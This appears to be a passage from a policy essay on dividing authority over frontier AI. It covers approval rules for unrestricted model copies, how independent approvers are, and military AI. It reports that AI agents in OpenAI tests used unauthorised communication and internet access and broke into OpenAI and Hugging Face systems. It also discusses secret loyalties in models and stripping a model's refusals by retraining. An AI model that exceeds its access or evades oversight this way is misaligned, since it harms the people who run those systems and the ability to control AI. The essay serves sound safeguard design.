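Limits on domestic use may be the hardest of the six to enforce. Forethought tentatively suggests a firm rule against fully autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. According to its later post, the only US rules specifically on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive that the department could withdraw at any time. Congress could put limits into the annual defence authorisation act instead. It should also let states and individuals sue to enforce them, because the Posse Comitatus Act relies on prosecutors who answer to the president. Surveillance probably needs a more flexible rule, since investigators may have good reason to search large amounts of data for someone planning an attack. The law could require a judge to approve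 each search.

### A private copy for the chief executive

Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer asks for a private copy of its newest model, without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The executive says it is for studying how foreign hackers might attack the company.

A chief executive who asks for an unrestricted version of a model could have an honest reason. Researchers sometimes need one to measure how dangerous a model could be, so banning such versions would hinder safety work. But most current safeguards would do little against a dishonest chief executive. A two-person rule like Anthropic's, for example, relies on employees who work for the chief executive.

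With divided authority, the request could go through these steps:

1. **Request.** The chief executive states in writing the purpose, the dates and who would use the model.
2. **Approval.** The head of security, a member of the independent board and the outside supervisor must all agree.
3. **Notice.** The regulator receives the signed approval before work begins.
4. **Preparation.** The training team makes the unrestricted version and hands it to the custodian.
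5. **Use.** The custodian runs it on monitored machines. The chief executive's staff can ask it questions but cannot take the weights away.
6. **Expiry.** After 14 days the custodian deletes this version, unless the three approvers agree to extend its use.

The chief executive would probably never get a private copy. Studying an attack requires only the model's answers, so the approvers could offer the company's security team supervised use instead. This would mean less privacy and a few days' delay for an honest chief executive, but a dishonest one would have to explain to three people why supervised use was not enough.

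The chief executive might try to replace the head of security with someone more agreeable. The rules should therefore let only the board make that change, and bar a new approver from voting on a request already under way.

It would be harder to stop the chief executive from asking a loyal engineer to retrain an ordinary copy until it no longer refused. Forethought calls for more research on this problem, because technical staff retrain models routinely. It suggests extra approvals for projects that use a lot of computing power, but removing a model's refusals may take very little.

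### How independent the approvers are

Three approvers could each block a dangerous request, much as the three officials could obstruct the general. If each would wrongly agree one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly agree one time in a thousand. If the chief executive appointed all three and they think alike, they may all wrongly agree nearly one time in ten.

Most groups are somewhere in between. Suppose the three follow a common lead in a share *s* of cases and judge independently in the rest, and the common lead is wrong one time in ten. The chance that all three wrongly agree is then *s* × 0.1 + (1 − *s*) × 0.001.

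| Share of cases in which they follow a common lead | Chance that all three wrongly agree |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 92 |
| 50% | About 1 in 20 |
| 90% | About 1 in 11 |

Suppose an action needs approval from three appointees, each of whom would wrongly approve it one time in ten. If they follow a common lead in just a tenth of cases, a wrong approval is about eleven times as likely as if they always decided independently. Adding more appointees of the same kind barely helps. With ten who follow a common lead half the time, the chance of a wrong approval is still about one in 20. But if three appointees always agree, replacing one with an independent outsider who is equally prone to error reduces the chance from one in ten to one in a hundred.

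These numbers are invented. The appointees may agree far more often than one time in ten if the request comes from the chief executive who chose them.

Approvers can also lose their independence by relying on the same AI model, even if none of them owes their job to anyone. If all three ask it to summarise the request, one misleading summary could fool them all.

### How AI differs from an army

Unlike a stolen bomb, stolen model weights can stay in their owner's possession, because a thief only needs to copy them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI systems as "infinitely scalable and replicable". Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a carmaker can recall its cars, which nobody can do with weights. A custodian therefore has to prevent the first leak, and has nothing to guard if a developer publishes its weights.

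Even after a leak, however, a plotter would need an enormous number of computers to run the millions of copies of a model in Forethought's scenarios, and the owners of those computers could refuse. That safeguard helps much less if the danger is one person who wants help with a biological weapon and needs only one copy.

Most divisions of military authority also depend on people who might refuse an order or, like some South Korean soldiers in 2024, carry it out half-heartedly. AI could replace such people. Davidson told AXRP that US law might already allow the military to program robots to obey only the commander in chief.

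Legislatures could require humans in certain posts, and governments could buy military AI from several developers so that one secret loyalty did not spread through the whole force. Agents that follow the law could also refuse some orders that a soldier would have refused. But Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, may not be illegal, and an agent that checked only the law might help with them. A military would also be unlikely to buy robots that carried out orders half-heartedly. In a later post, Forethought suggests that AI researchers organise now to demand limits on how companies and governments use their work, since companies still depend on them.

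Companies also differ from governments in that nobody elects a chief executive and no legislature can vote against one. Caputo thinks this makes internal checks more important, because a developer's promise to benefit humanity competes with its need for profit. A company can also leave a contract or move its work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and conclude that contracts can bind willing developers while a legislature writes a law for the rest.

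*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) emphasises that a government remains legally accountable for what happens when its military uses AI, even if it depends on companies for models and computers. This supports the Pentagon's objection to a supplier that can veto lawful operations. It is a weaker argument against letting a supplier refuse work before it begins, because a company that declines to build a weapon is not interfering with an officer who is already under attack. Forethought wants contracts that let both the company and the government refuse particularly dangerous projects.

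Outside approval carries its own risk because it gives officials power over developers. A president who feared that rivals would use AI to seize power might put allies in charge of the safeguards. Letting the company's board, the regulator and the legislature each appoint one approver would make this harder, though a president whose party controlled the legislature might still manage it.

All these checks take time. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a government project could not yet meet the proposed safety standards for much more powerful models, and thinks it should accept the delay. In a later post, Forethought worries more about falling behind, because a democracy that adopts AI too slowly may lose to a foreign rival. A power-seeking leader can also more easily justify removing rules that are burdensome.

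Slow approvals are best kept for rare decisions. A five-day review would add less than 6% to a 90-day training run, but it would be too slow for a security fix that has to go out the same day. Stopping should also be easier than starting, as it is in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan.

But five days may be too short to find a serious problem. In May 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised communication and internet access by AI agents in tests, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Between May and July, the agents broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another AI company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long a model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. They caution that neither number measures a model's safety.

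A developer that alone accepted binding stops on training and release could also fall behind its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have them take effect only after a set number of developers had signed up. Until then, they ask each developer to take steps it can take alone, such as publishing who holds each power and who can override them.
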